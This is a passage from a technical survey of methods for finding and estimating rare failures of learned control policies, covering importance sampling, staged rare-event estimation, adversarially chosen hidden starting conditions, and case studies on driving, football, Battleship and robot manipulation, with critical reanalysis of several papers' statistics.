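This approach relies on weak and strong versions of a policy failing in related ways. Suppose that early in training a humanoid robot falls from most poses with its weight on one leg, and that after training it falls from those poses only when its body is also twisted. The predictor will rank one-legged poses highest, which narrows the search to the right region. But if training fixed that weakness and the robot now fell from a deep crouch instead, the predictor would keep proposing one-legged poses, and the search could do worse than random sampling. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022), a follow-up study, explains that the predictor's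 estimates have to be right only up to a constant factor. If every estimate is a thousand times too high, the ranking of the starts is unchanged.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. For the car, the median search found a first failure after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 with random starts. For the humanoid, it took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000. These counts exclude training the predictor, which takes computing time but no new simulations because it uses rollouts the developers already have. Uesato and colleagues describe evaluations that take minutes to hours instead of days.

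A simpler way to use the training records is to replay the starts that made earlier versions of the policy fail. This can miss failures completely because, according to the 2022 follow-up, a well-trained policy has usually learned from exactly those starts and no longer fails on them. Replay is also limited to starts that came up in training, whereas a predictor can rank new ones.

Rare failures also matter when a developer chooses between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 policies, and 36 never failed under random testing. If each had the same number of runs, the rule of three gives the same upper limit on the failure rate for all 36, so a developer who relied on random tests would have to pick one arbitrarily. A search that concentrates on dangerous starts can still distinguish between them.

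The evidence for the method comes from two tasks in which the testers had full training records. A tester who receives only a finished policy from a supplier has no such records. Adding noise to the policy's actions is one way to create a weaker version, but the resulting failures may come more from the noise than from the policy.

### The worst start and the failure rate

A search that finds a failure shows that the policy can fail, but not how much the failure matters. That depends on how often the policy will encounter such starting states. The failure rate measures this frequency, but only for a stated distribution of starting states.

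Starting 60 metres away, the braking car hits the queue if its speed is above 15.5 metres per second. On a road where speeds are normally distributed with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 3, it crashes in 31% of runs. On a slower road with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it crashes in about one run in 8,000. If the admissible set allows speeds up to 20, the worst start is 20 metres per second on both roads. A city deciding where to allow the car would need the two rates. If a hostile person could choose the start, the rates would be irrelevant and the worst start would be the right thing to measure.

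Developers can also use the failure rate to compare policies that perform similarly on average. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) tested two policies for driving a simulated racing car on random tracks, counting a reward of 150 or less as a catastrophic failure. The policies' average rewards were 903 and 899. The policy with the higher average failed about 25 times in a million runs, and the other failed fewer than ten times.

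### Importance sampling

A tester can't estimate a failure rate directly from starting states selected with a predictor, because the selection favors dangerous states. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run.

Let p(x₀) be the probability of the start x₀ under the ordinary distribution, and r(x₀) the probability that a run from it fails. The failure rate μ is the sum of p(x₀)·r(x₀) over all starts. The tester draws starts from a different distribution q, called the proposal, and gives each run the weight w = p(x₀)/q(x₀). The estimate of μ is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs. If q makes a start ten times more common than it would ordinarily be, each failure from it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate equals μ on average, because q·(p/q)·r equals p·r, as long as q gives some probability to every start from which a run can fail.

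The choice of q determines how much the estimate varies. A single run contributes w if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the average square of its contribution is the sum of q·w²·r, which equals the sum of p²·r/q. The average itself is fixed at μ, so the best proposal is the one that makes this sum smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(sum of p√r)² ≤ (sum of p²r/q) × (sum of q),

and the sum of q is 1. The two sides are equal when q is proportional to p√r. The best proposal therefore weights each start by the square root of its failure probability.

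Weighting by the failure probability itself can be useless, though it sounds more natural. Suppose 1% of starts are bad and lead to failure once in a hundred runs, while the rest do so once in a million. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 9,900. The table gives the number of runs needed for a standard error of half the true rate.

| Starts weighted by | Share of runs from bad starts | Runs needed |
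|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability, p | 1% | 39,600 |
| Probability times risk, p·r | 99% | 39,600 |
| Probability times square root of risk, p√r | 50% | 1,550 |

With q proportional to p·r, only 1% of the runs begin from the safer starts, and a failure from one of those has a weight of about 101. The estimate is therefore slightly too low most of the time and far too high when, rarely, such a failure occurs. If every start has some chance of failing, this proposal never improves on random testing, because the sum of p²·r/q equals μ, the same as without weighting.

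The square root makes no difference if the outcome is deterministic. Then r is 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the best proposal draws only failing starts, in proportion to p. Lipkis and Agogino give this version and apply importance sampling to a runway example whose true failure rate, 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, they can calculate by formula. At that rate, random testing would need trillions of runs to see one failure. Ten million weighted samples gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

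Nobody knows r in advance, so Uesato and colleagues used the failure predictor instead. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 750 episodes for the car, compared with 11,000 under random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. These reductions of about 15 and 34 times are much smaller than the 200 and 3,300 times for finding a first failure. An estimate has to account for every dangerous region, including those where the predictor is wrong, while a search can stop at the first one it finds.

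### Estimates that are precise and wrong

If the proposal almost never draws one kind of failure, a typical test will contain no examples of it, and the estimate will leave it out. The estimate is still right on average, because the rare runs that do fail this way get enormous weights.

Agreement between repeated trials is poor evidence that an estimated failure rate is right. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer tested the cross-entropy method on a controller that balances a pendulum. This standard technique repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous samples so far. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the method settled on falls to one side. In ten trials its estimates averaged 54% below the true rate, and they varied so little that a tester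 who didn't know the true rate would have trusted them. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), reports the same pattern. A version of the cross-entropy method badly underestimated the failure rate on two of the paper's tasks, with almost no variance on either. On a third task, one of the paper's own methods gave an estimate about ten times too low, with less variance than its competitors.

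A defensive mixture limits how large the importance weights can get. The tester draws a share α of the starts from the predictor's distribution and the rest from the ordinary distribution, p. The combined distribution, q, is then at least (1 − α)·p everywhere, so no weight p/q can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is one half.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this cap to prove an upper limit on the failure rate. With confidence 1 − β, the rate is at most

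Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the cap. When the proposal matches the failures well, V is small, and the limit approaches the true rate faster than it would under random testing.

The limit was tested on sets of starting states that were safe according to a simplified model. In one test, a car follows another and must brake in time. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but in the test the car could brake at only 3. It crashed from 0.845% of the starts, nearly all of them in a thin region at the edge of the set, and the weighted limit came close to this figure much sooner than the ordinary one. Weighting helped only slightly for a quadrotor that had to hold its height. After a million runs the weighted limit was 0.0138 and the ordinary limit 0.0143, with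 a true rate of about 0.0137. At that rate, random testing produces about 13,700 failures in a million runs, so there is little left to improve.

The formula is also a poor choice when the test finds no failures. Z and V are then zero, and with α at one half and 95% confidence the remaining term gives a limit of about 17/N. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 6/N, because on average half the runs come from the ordinary distribution, so each run has at least a μ/2 chance of showing a failure that occurs at rate μ. That is still twice the limit from N ordinary runs. Importance sampling is useful when it finds failures, but a tester who expects none gets a tighter limit from ordinary runs.

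### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another approach breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If one start in ten brings an aircraft below 300 metres, one in ten of those brings it below 100, and one in ten of those leads to a crash, then the crash rate is one in a thousand. The tester never has to estimate a probability below 10%. This requires a graded safety score, such as the robustness degree, instead of a yes/no outcome.

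Neural bridge sampling, the method that Sinha and colleagues introduced, replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual ones. It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and simulate them.
2. Define a new distribution that favours conditions closer to failure. Choose its strength so that it still overlaps well with the previous one.
3. Resample the set in favour of the more dangerous conditions, then move each one by a series of small random steps. The gradient of the safety score guides these steps towards failure, and the ordinary distribution keeps them plausible.
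4. Estimate the ratio between the two distributions' total weights, using samples from both.
5. Repeat until a large enough share of the set fails, then multiply the ratios together and by that share.

The "bridge" is an intermediate distribution used in the fourth step. The "neural" part is a network that reshapes each distribution into a standard bell curve, which increases the overlap between neighbouring distributions and makes oddly shaped failure regions easier to explore.

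For a given accuracy, the number of runs random testing needs grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of failure, while the number bridge sampling needs grows with the square of log p. When p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, random testing takes a thousand times as many runs and bridge sampling about four times as many. For failures more common than about one in a thousand, bridge sampling isn't worth the extra work, and random testing did better in an artificial example.

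On each problem, every method had the same budget of between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the true rate, calculated from the mean squared errors over ten trials.

| System | True failure rate | Random testing | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 10% |
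| Rocket landing, second design | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 9% |
| Racing car, higher average reward | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 48% |
| Racing car, lower average reward | about 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 35% |

The car in the valley is the most relevant system for a search over starting states. Other researchers had proved that its neural controller would succeed from every position in a given range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting velocity, and the controller failed 16 times in a million. The proof was correct, but it covered only starts at rest, and the failures occurred at velocities close to zero. The failures formed such an irregular region of starting states that two simpler staged methods did worse than random testing.

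The racing cars were harder because the simulator provided no gradients. Sinha and colleagues instead took gradients from a Gaussian process fitted to the scores, and this still cut the error by more than half. They assumed throughout that the ordinary distribution of starting conditions was known. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the estimated failure rate can be precise but inaccurate.

### Tests since 2025

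Much of the recent work deals with disturbances that continue throughout the run. The weights are then harder to control, because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the run has a weight of almost 14,000. An adversary that acts only at time zero avoids this problem because each run has only one weight.

Delecki and colleagues reduce the variation by letting the proposal depend on the current state, so that it adds a disturbance only where it matters. They tested this on the F-16 autopilot, with a fixed starting state and sensor errors over 200 steps. The true failure rate was 6.6 in 100,000. With 50,000 samples per trial, the average error was 9%, compared with 74% for random testing and 113% for the cross-entropy method. The search learned to corrupt the measured roll angle just before the autopilot would have pulled up, which delayed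 the manoeuvre.

Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, can represent several kinds of failure at once. In one scenario from *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a diffusion model scored 0.89 on a measure of how well its samples matched the true failures, while the cross-entropy method scored 0.64. In another scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of two kinds and too many of a rare kind.

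Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two thousand random runs produced no collisions, which by the rule of three puts the collision rate below 0.15% under their model of the errors. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion model, retrained repeatedly on the 30% of error sequences that came closest to a collision, caused a collision in 3.1% of runs.

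Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash, because both describe runs in which the adversary chose the errors. The diffusion model's lower percentage may be the more useful result, because its failures were more varied and needed far less improbable errors, while adaptive stress testing kept finding variations on one pattern. Warner and colleagues examined nine of the diffusion model's collisions. They classed four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can, and attributed the other five to the planner.

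The recent failure predictor most similar to the original is in He, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. It learns from a robot's own successes and failures and guides both further training and the final test. For a simulated four-legged robot on uneven terrain, about 120,000 weighted runs gave a failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000 before the extra training and 1.5 in 10,000 after it. The same number of random runs would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy, enough to estimate its failure rate with a relative standard error of 15%, so the weighting may have helped at this rate but was not necessary.

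Weighted testing is more useful on physical robots, where every run takes a person's time. He and colleagues had a robot arm put a banana on a plate, and varied the objects' starting positions. From 50 trials, the estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved one (1.3% to 6.6%). But the weights were so uneven that the 50 trials carried about as much information as 12.4 equally weighted ones. This effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and a tester should report it with any weighted estimate. The intervals come from resampling the same 50 trials, so they can't account for kinds of failure that didn't occur in those trials.

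## Starting conditions the policy cannot observe

A robot's starting condition may include things that its sensors do not measure, such as the weight of a sealed box or the wear on a brake. The policy then has to start acting without this information. If the policy can observe the full starting condition and the designer can choose any policy, the worst-case performance is the same whether the designer chooses the policy first or the adversary chooses the start first. When part of the starting condition is hidden, the order can matter, and choosing some actions at random may improve the policy's worst-case performance.

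### A prize behind one of two doors

Suppose the adversary puts a prize behind the left or the right door, and the policy opens doors until it finds the prize. The policy's score is the number of doors it opens, and lower is better.

A deterministic policy always opens the same door first. An adversary who knows the policy puts the prize behind the other door, so the policy has to open both doors to find it. If the adversary has to place the prize first, and the designer learns where it is before choosing the policy, the policy has to open only one door.

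The difference disappears if both sides can randomise. Let q be the probability that the policy opens the left door first, and p the probability that the prize is behind it. The policy opens a second door only if its first guess is wrong, so the average cost is

1 + q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

With q = ½ the average cost is 1.5 for every p, and with p = ½ it is 1.5 for every q. The policy can therefore guarantee an average cost of at most 1.5, and the adversary can guarantee at least 1.5, whoever goes first. The player who goes first reveals only the probabilities, not the door drawn. An adversary who goes first therefore needs a distribution over starts, because the designer could prepare for any single start.

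As Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues point out in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an adversary who has already seen the policy can still pick the worst single start. A tester with a fixed policy is in the same position. If the policy tosses a coin, both doors have an average cost of 1.5.

If the tester fixes the simulator's random seed, the coin-tossing policy opens the same door first in every rollout, and the search will find a worst cost of 2. That is the right answer only if a real adversary could predict the coin. Otherwise the tester should use fresh seeds and average the cost over them.

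Knowing the adversary's best distribution also isn't enough to choose a policy. When the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, always opening the left one first takes 1.5 tries on average, and no policy does better. Yet that policy's worst case is still 2 tries. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the general point that a best reply to the worst distribution need not be the policy with the best worst case, which may have to be a mixture of several best replies. Training a policy to be optimal on the hardest distribution can therefore leave it with predictable behavior that is easy to exploit.

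Regret, the policy's cost minus the lowest achievable cost, becomes ambiguous too. A reference controller given the prize's location opens one door, so the coin-tossing policy has a regret of 0.5. A reference given only that the doors are equally likely averages 1.5, the same as the policy, so the regret is zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues define both versions and prove that the second can depend on who moves first, even with randomisation. In the door example, if the adversary moves first, it can't force any regret under the second version, because the designer knows the same probabilities the reference is given. If the policy moves first, the adversary can always force at least 0.5.

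### Solving the game with more starts

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model of a decision-maker who receives incomplete information about the state. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study a version in which an adversary picks the initial probability distribution from a permitted set. They find the adversary's best choice with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. For the two doors, the program is to choose p and v so that v is as large as possible, subject to

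- v ≤ 2 − p, the average cost of opening the left door first;
- v ≤ 1 + p, the average cost of opening the right door first.

The solution is p = ½ and v = 1.5. The dual program gives the probabilities with which the policy should mix its two orders.

The number of deterministic policies grows very quickly with the length of the task, so larger problems need approximations. Bovy and colleagues repeatedly find the worst distribution for the policies they have so far and then improve the policies for it. They tested this on a task in which a rover looks for good rocks on a grid. On a three-by-three grid with one good rock, finding a robust policy took 2.1 times as long as solving each case separately when there were two rocks in total, 17.7 times with three and 65.1 times with four. On a five-by-five grid with two rocks far from the rover, an hour wasn't enough to find a robust policy.

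Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) have since published a faster algorithm in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*. They also show that with n possible starts, a mixture of at most n deterministic policies is enough to achieve the best guarantee. This is because each deterministic policy can be represented as a point whose n coordinates are its average payoffs, one for each start. Mixing policies averages their points, and matching the best guarantee never takes more than n points.

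Mixing the best actions for each start doesn't always give the highest guaranteed success rate. In an example from Brice and colleagues, an agent takes a single action without knowing which of two starts it is in. An equal mix of the best action for the first start and the best action for the second guarantees a success rate of only 50%. An equal mix of two other actions, neither of which is best from either start, guarantees 75%.

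A tester with a fixed policy needs no mixtures and only has to estimate the n average costs and take the largest.

### Battleship as a hidden start

Ahuja studies hidden starts with the game of Battleship, in which one player places ships on a grid and the other fires at cells until all the ships have sunk. The ship layout is the hidden starting condition and stays fixed during the game. Each shot reveals only whether it hit, missed or sank a ship. The cost is the number of shots, which is at most 100 because the policy never fires at any of the grid's 100 cells twice. In Ahuja's terms, the policy is the "attacker", who fires, and the adversary is the "defender", who places the ships.

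Let L(π, z) be the average cost of the deterministic policy π on the layout z. If the designer picks π with probability μ(π) and the adversary picks z with probability ρ(z), the average cost V(μ, ρ) is the sum of μ(π)·ρ(z)·L(π, z) over all policies and layouts. Ahuja proves that

min over μ of max over ρ of V(μ, ρ) = max over ρ of min over μ of V(μ, ρ),

so the order of moves makes no difference once both sides can randomise. The proof has four steps:

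1. A game has a limited number of shots, and each shot has a limited number of outcomes, so there are finitely many possible histories.
2. A deterministic policy assigns one shot to each history, so there are finitely many deterministic policies.
3. The permitted set of distributions has flat sides and finitely many corners, and every distribution in it is a weighted average of the corners.
4. A table with a row for each policy and a column for each corner therefore describes the whole game, and von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem covers every zero-sum game of this kind.

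The table is far too large to write down, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the best policy. The theorem also assumes the designer can use any policy that remembers the whole history. Ahuja's neural networks receive only a map of hits, misses and untried cells, which leaves out some of the information from the shots.

The average cost of a fixed policy is linear in the probabilities of the starting layouts, so the worst distribution is at a corner of the permitted set. If every distribution is allowed, the corners are single layouts, but in a smaller set they may be mixtures. For example, suppose the prize must be behind the left door with a probability p between 0.3 and 0.6. A policy that opens the left door first has an average cost of 2 − p, which is highest, at 1.7, when p = 0.3. The tester can measure the cost from each start once and then calculate the average at every corner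 without further simulations.

How often each cell contains a ship doesn't determine how hard a distribution of layouts is for a fixed policy, as Ahuja shows with a small example. The hidden start consists of two bits. The policy sees the first and guesses that the second is the same, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Under one distribution the bits are always equal, and under another they always differ. Each bit is 1 half the time under both, but the average loss is 0 under the first distribution and 1 under the second. A policy designed for the second distribution would guess the opposite and also have a loss of 0, so the example applies only to policies that are already fixed.

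The same problem can arise when the policy can't observe a robot's load or the floor's friction. Separate ranges for the two don't show how often a heavy load coincides with a slippery floor, and that combination may be what makes the robot fall.

### Training on harder layouts

Ahuja trained policies under three regimes, each with three random seeds and two million shots per run. Regime A used only uniformly random layouts. Regime B used a fixed mixture of uniform and altered layouts, and regime C alternated between uniform and harder ones. Ahuja then measured each policy on uniform layouts and on layouts with the ships spread out. The table also includes three hand-written policies for comparison, the last two of which track where the remaining ships could be.

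| Policy | Mean shots, uniform | Mean shots, spread out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime A | 90.0 | 100.3 | 10.3 |
| Regime B | 91.3 | 94.5 | 3.1 |
| Regime C | 93.3 | 84.4 | −8.9 |
| Random shooting | 96.0 | 95.5 | −0.5 |
| Probability map | 44.7 | 49.5 | 4.8 |
| Particle belief | 48.2 | 51.1 | 2.9 |

One of the numbers for regime A must be wrong. Ahuja reports a mean of 100.33 shots on spread-out layouts, but an average of 100.00 over the worst 10% of games. The average of the worst games can't be lower than the average of all games, and no game can last more than 100 shots. If the true mean is at most 100, the gap is at most about 10, so regime A probably still has the largest gap.

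The differences between the regimes are large compared with the variation between seeds, which is good evidence that the choice of training layouts changed the gap. But the gap is a poor measure of quality. Random shooting has almost no gap, and the probability map has a larger gap than regime B even though it needs only about half as many shots on both kinds of layout. Regime C has a negative gap because its policies do better on spread-out layouts than on uniform ones, but they need about three more shots on uniform layouts than regime A's policies do. A tester should report both means along with the gap.

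Random shooting fires at the cells in random order, so its expected number of shots is the same on every layout, as with the coin toss and the two doors. The difference between its two averages is therefore due to chance. Any policy that averages more than about 96 shots on some set of layouts has a worse worst case than random shooting, and the policy from regime A exceeds that average. The policies from regimes B and C beat random shooting on both kinds of layout, but mostly by small margins, and they could still do worse on some individual layouts.

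The training objective may have contributed to these weak results. It weights each shot 1% less than the one before, so the difference between a game of 90 shots and one of 100 counts as only about 3.9 shots. Very long games therefore matter less in training than in Ahuja's evaluation.

### Detecting a weak adversary

In a second experiment, the adversary was also a learned policy. Ahuja froze the shooting policy, trained the adversary to produce difficult layouts for it, and then retrained the shooting policy on an equal mixture of those layouts and uniformly sampled ones. Each seed went through three rounds. A distribution of layouts is useful here because a shooting policy trained on a single layout could memorise it.

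It is hard to tell whether the adversary has learned anything. Ahuja's test takes the frozen policy's average shot count on the adversary's layouts and subtracts its average on uniform layouts. If the adversary can choose uniform layouts, its best possible result is at least zero, so a result of −2 means that it is at least 2 shots short of the best it could do.

A positive result is much less informative, because an adversary that adds half a shot passes the test even if another permitted distribution would add ten. The same reasoning works with any permitted distribution as the baseline, so a tester who already knows a hard one should use it.

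These are the results, in shots, when the adversary had 50,000 training steps per round:

| Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | −2.15 | −0.14 | 0.26 |
| 123 | 1.47 | 1.93 | −1.35 |
| 777 | −1.93 | 0.18 | 3.19 |

Five results are positive and four are negative, and the average is 0.16. Ahuja attributes the negative results to too little training of the adversary. As evidence, Ahuja reports that the result for the first round of seed 42 rose from −1.42 to 0.10 when the adversary trained for 200,000 steps instead of 50,000.

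This comparison uses one run at the larger budget. Its baseline of −1.42 also differs from the −2.15 in the table, although the seed, round and budget are the same. For the second round of seed 42, the two experiments gave −0.14 and −2.02, a difference of 1.88, which is larger than the 1.52 that Ahuja attributes to the extra training.

Ahuja also derives a margin of error for the test. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the games are independent and that each lasts between 0 and 100 shots. With 50 games on the adversary's layouts, 100 on uniform ones and 95% confidence, the margin is

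100·√(ln 80/100) + 100·√(ln 80/200) = 20.9 + 14.8 ≈ 36 shots.

The largest measured difference is 3.19 shots, so the bound doesn't establish the sign of any of the nine results. Ahuja describes the bound as a conservative check. A less conservative calculation uses the actual variation between games. If the learned policies' shot counts vary as much between games as the probability map's, with a standard deviation of about 9, the standard error of each difference is about 1.6 shots. Only the largest difference would then be more than two standard errors from zero, and the chance of at least one that large among nine results is nearly one in three even if the adversary has no effect.

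Noise may also explain an apparent success of the retraining. Ahuja reports how much the shooting policy's cost on the adversary's layouts changed after each round. By the paper's definition, an improvement should be negative, but the reported numbers are consistent only if positive values are improvements. On that reading, the policy improved in exactly the five rounds where the adversary appeared strong and got worse in the other four. The measures of the adversary's strength and the policy's improvement both use the same average of 50 games by the old policy on the adversary's layouts. If that average is too high by chance, the adversary looks stronger and the retraining looks more effective. Using a separate set of games for each measure would remove this link.

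Certifying a difference of 3 shots with Ahuja's bound would take about 9,700 games on each kind of layout. If the standard deviation is 9 shots, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would exclude zero after about 70 games of each kind for a difference of 3 shots, and about 620 for a difference of 1.

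## What searches have found in learned policies

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues ran an early search of this kind in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learval via Worst-Case Analysis*. They studied agents that navigate procedurally generated 3D mazes from a first-person view and whose average performance on these mazes had reached human level. They searched over the structure of the maze, which is fixed before the agent moves, and found mazes where the agents never reached the goal. Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple.

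Because the mazes are simple, their difficulty is unlikely to explain the failures. The failures also transferred to other agents, including some with very different network architectures, which suggests a shared cause, such as a bias in the training mazes, more than a quirk of one network. Two members of the team, Jonathan Uesato and Ananya Kumar, also worked on the failure predictor used to find rare crashes of a simulated car and rare falls of a simulated humanoid.

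### Errors in a strong football policy

TiZero is a policy that plays Google Research Football, a simulated game with 11 players on each side. It controls a team's ten outfield players, and the game's own software controls the goalkeeper. Its training took 45 days on a large computer cluster. The adversary of Samvelyan and colleagues chooses the starting positions of the 20 outfield players and the ball, which are described by 42 numbers. The game then runs for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. A policy scores 1 if its side gets a goal, −1 if it concedes one and 0 otherwise.

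A search for the single worst start would tend to return many versions of the same error. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted variety, so they built on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that keeps the best start of each type:

1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. Reserve one place in each cell for every reference policy.
2. Pick a stored start and move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
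3. Estimate TiZero's regret at the new start, using the same reference policy.
4. Store the new start if its cell is empty or holds a start with lower regret.

With 51 references, the archive can hold 8,160 starts. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days.

Both baselines for the search drew random starts. One kept no archive and found no weakness. The other stored the worst starts in the same kind of archive as the full search. It matched the full search at first but then fell behind, because it never used the bad starts it had already found to generate new ones. In the full search, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero on about 90% of the stored starts. The references scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other runs ended without a goal.

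Luck in the four-run averages probably accounts for some of this regret. Suppose two identical policies each score in half of their runs from some start. The chance that the first scores in all four runs and the second in none is 1 in 256, and the second policy's estimated regret is then 1 although its true regret is zero. In 5,000 tests of such starts, this would happen about 20 times, and the archive keeps these cases. The risk is greatest for the late training versions of TiZero, which gave the highest estimates and are presumably the most similar to the finished policy.

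The recordings are better evidence than the averages. From some starts, TiZero passes to players who are clearly offside, or shoots into its own goal without any pressure. In one recording, a player runs back and forth over the same patch of grass. TiZero also sprints all the time, even while shooting, which makes it miss easy chances. Its defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a slow-moving attacker can walk past three of them and score.

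That last example shows why it is hard to tell what caused a goal. TiZero is the opponent in every run, so a reference policy may score because it attacks better than TiZero or because TiZero defends badly against an unfamiliar style. Both are faults in TiZero, but a designer has to watch the rollout to know which one to fix.

### Objects with altered shapes

The adversary can also change the object a robot handles. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for small deformations of an object that make a robot arm fail. The object's shape isn't part of the robot's state, but it is part of the starting condition because it stays the same throughout the run.

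The tests covered a policy that grasps household objects, two that plug in a USB connector, and one that opens drawers. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, receives pictures of the object from several sides with numbered points drawn on it. It proposes a few points to move, while others stay fixed. Software then bends the surface smoothly to fit. The model did poorly on USB connectors, probably because its training data included few of them, so a person can choose the points too.

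The search tries ten shapes per round for ten rounds. In each round, it keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and again moves a random half of their points. For grasping, the simulator tests each shape 64 times with the object in slightly different positions, so a search on one object takes 6,400 attempts. Searches took half an hour to four hours on one graphics card.

Goel and colleagues compared several versions of the method on 22 household objects. The last column gives the largest fall in success rate, as a percentage of the rate on the original shape, averaged over the objects. A fall from 80% to 20%, for example, counts as 75%.

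| Points moved | How they move | Largest relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | at random | 63.3% |
| Random choice | by search | 68.4% |
| All candidates | by search | 71.4% |
| Chosen by the model | at random | 65.1% |
| Chosen by the model | by search | 76.3% |

Random bending alone causes most of the drop in success rate. The full method adds 13 percentage points, a useful gain but much smaller than the 76.3% figure suggests on its own. Large distortions aren't necessary to cause failures. With a cap on how far the points could move on average, the grasping policy's success rate still fell by 58.3%, and that of the plug policy that relies on position readings fell by 60.9%.

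They then printed four of the shapes in plastic and gave them to real robot arms.

| Object | Original shape | Altered shape | Trials per shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first alteration | 90% | 22.5% | 40 |
| USB plug, second alteration | 90% | 55% | 40 |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | 20 |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | 20 |

In simulation, the two plugs had success rates of 25% and 45%. With 40 trials, the margin of error on the 55% is about 15 points either way, so both results agree with the simulator. This is strong evidence that those failures are real, although four shapes are a small sample. The simulated and printed plugs were also simplified into convex pieces in the same way, which makes agreement more likely than for an ordinary manufactured part. Goel and colleagues warn that other tasks may not transfer as well.

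### Scores that look like failure rates

*RoboFail* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2024) lets the adversary change the look of a scene, for example by turning the table or the cube red. The policies under test control simulated arms that stack, push and reach, and some also take joint readings or written instructions as input. The adversary is a learned policy too. It earns 1,000 points when the arm fails and loses a little when the arm succeeds.

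After training the adversary, Sagar and Senanayake use its probability of choosing each change as what they call the failure probability. These probabilities add up to 1 over the nine possible changes, so they can't be failure rates. If an arm failed every time under all nine, each change would get about 11%. If it failed in 5% of runs under one change and never under the others, a fully trained adversary would choose that change almost every time, so the change's "failure probability" would be close to 100%. They warn that a low number doesn't necessarily mean a low risk, but they also interpret the number as the probability of failure in that scene.

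With only nine changes, a tester can run each one 100 times. That takes 900 runs and estimates each failure rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. A learned adversary becomes more useful when changes can be combined, since nine changes that can each be on or off make 512 scenes. Sagar and Senanayake don't compare their adversary with random choice, so the size of its advantage is unknown.

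*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024), the method's successor, handles changes that nobody has listed in advance. It starts with a limited set of rollouts, each labelled as a success or a failure. A network turns the image and a short description of each rollout into 512 numbers, placing rollouts with the same outcome close together and those with different outcomes far apart. The adversary then moves through this space. At each step, it assumes that its current point has the same outcome as the nearest labelled rollout, and it receives a smaller reward the further away that rollout is.

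These steps need no simulator or robot, so the adversary can take many of them. Sagar and colleagues found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses this way than with vision-language models, which predict failures without interacting with the policy. But the labelled rollouts limit what the search can discover, because nothing steers the adversary towards a kind of failure that appears in none of them. Some points in the space also correspond to no possible scene. The search therefore produces only candidates, which the tester still has to check by running the policy.

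Wang and Liu also search without new rollouts when they choose where to put up to three extra objects in the Overcooked kitchen. They record the policy playing from the standard start. For each object they could add, they use the gradient of the policy network to estimate how much it would lower the probability of the policy's usual action, and sum these estimates over the recorded steps.

Each object affects a separate part of the network's input, so the estimated effects add up, and the best attack combines the objects with the largest effects. In a kitchen with 20 empty counters, there are 9,120 ways to put an onion or a dish on three of them, but the attack needs only 40 estimates. This is a white-box method, meaning the tester has to see inside the network.

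The shortcut assumes that the objects stay where they are and that the cooks otherwise follow the recorded path. It ignores chain reactions, in which one odd action leads to a state the recording never reached, and combinations that do more harm together than separately. Wang and Liu measured the final scores by running the game, so the damage is real, but other placements within the same limit could do more damage.

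### Mapping the boundary

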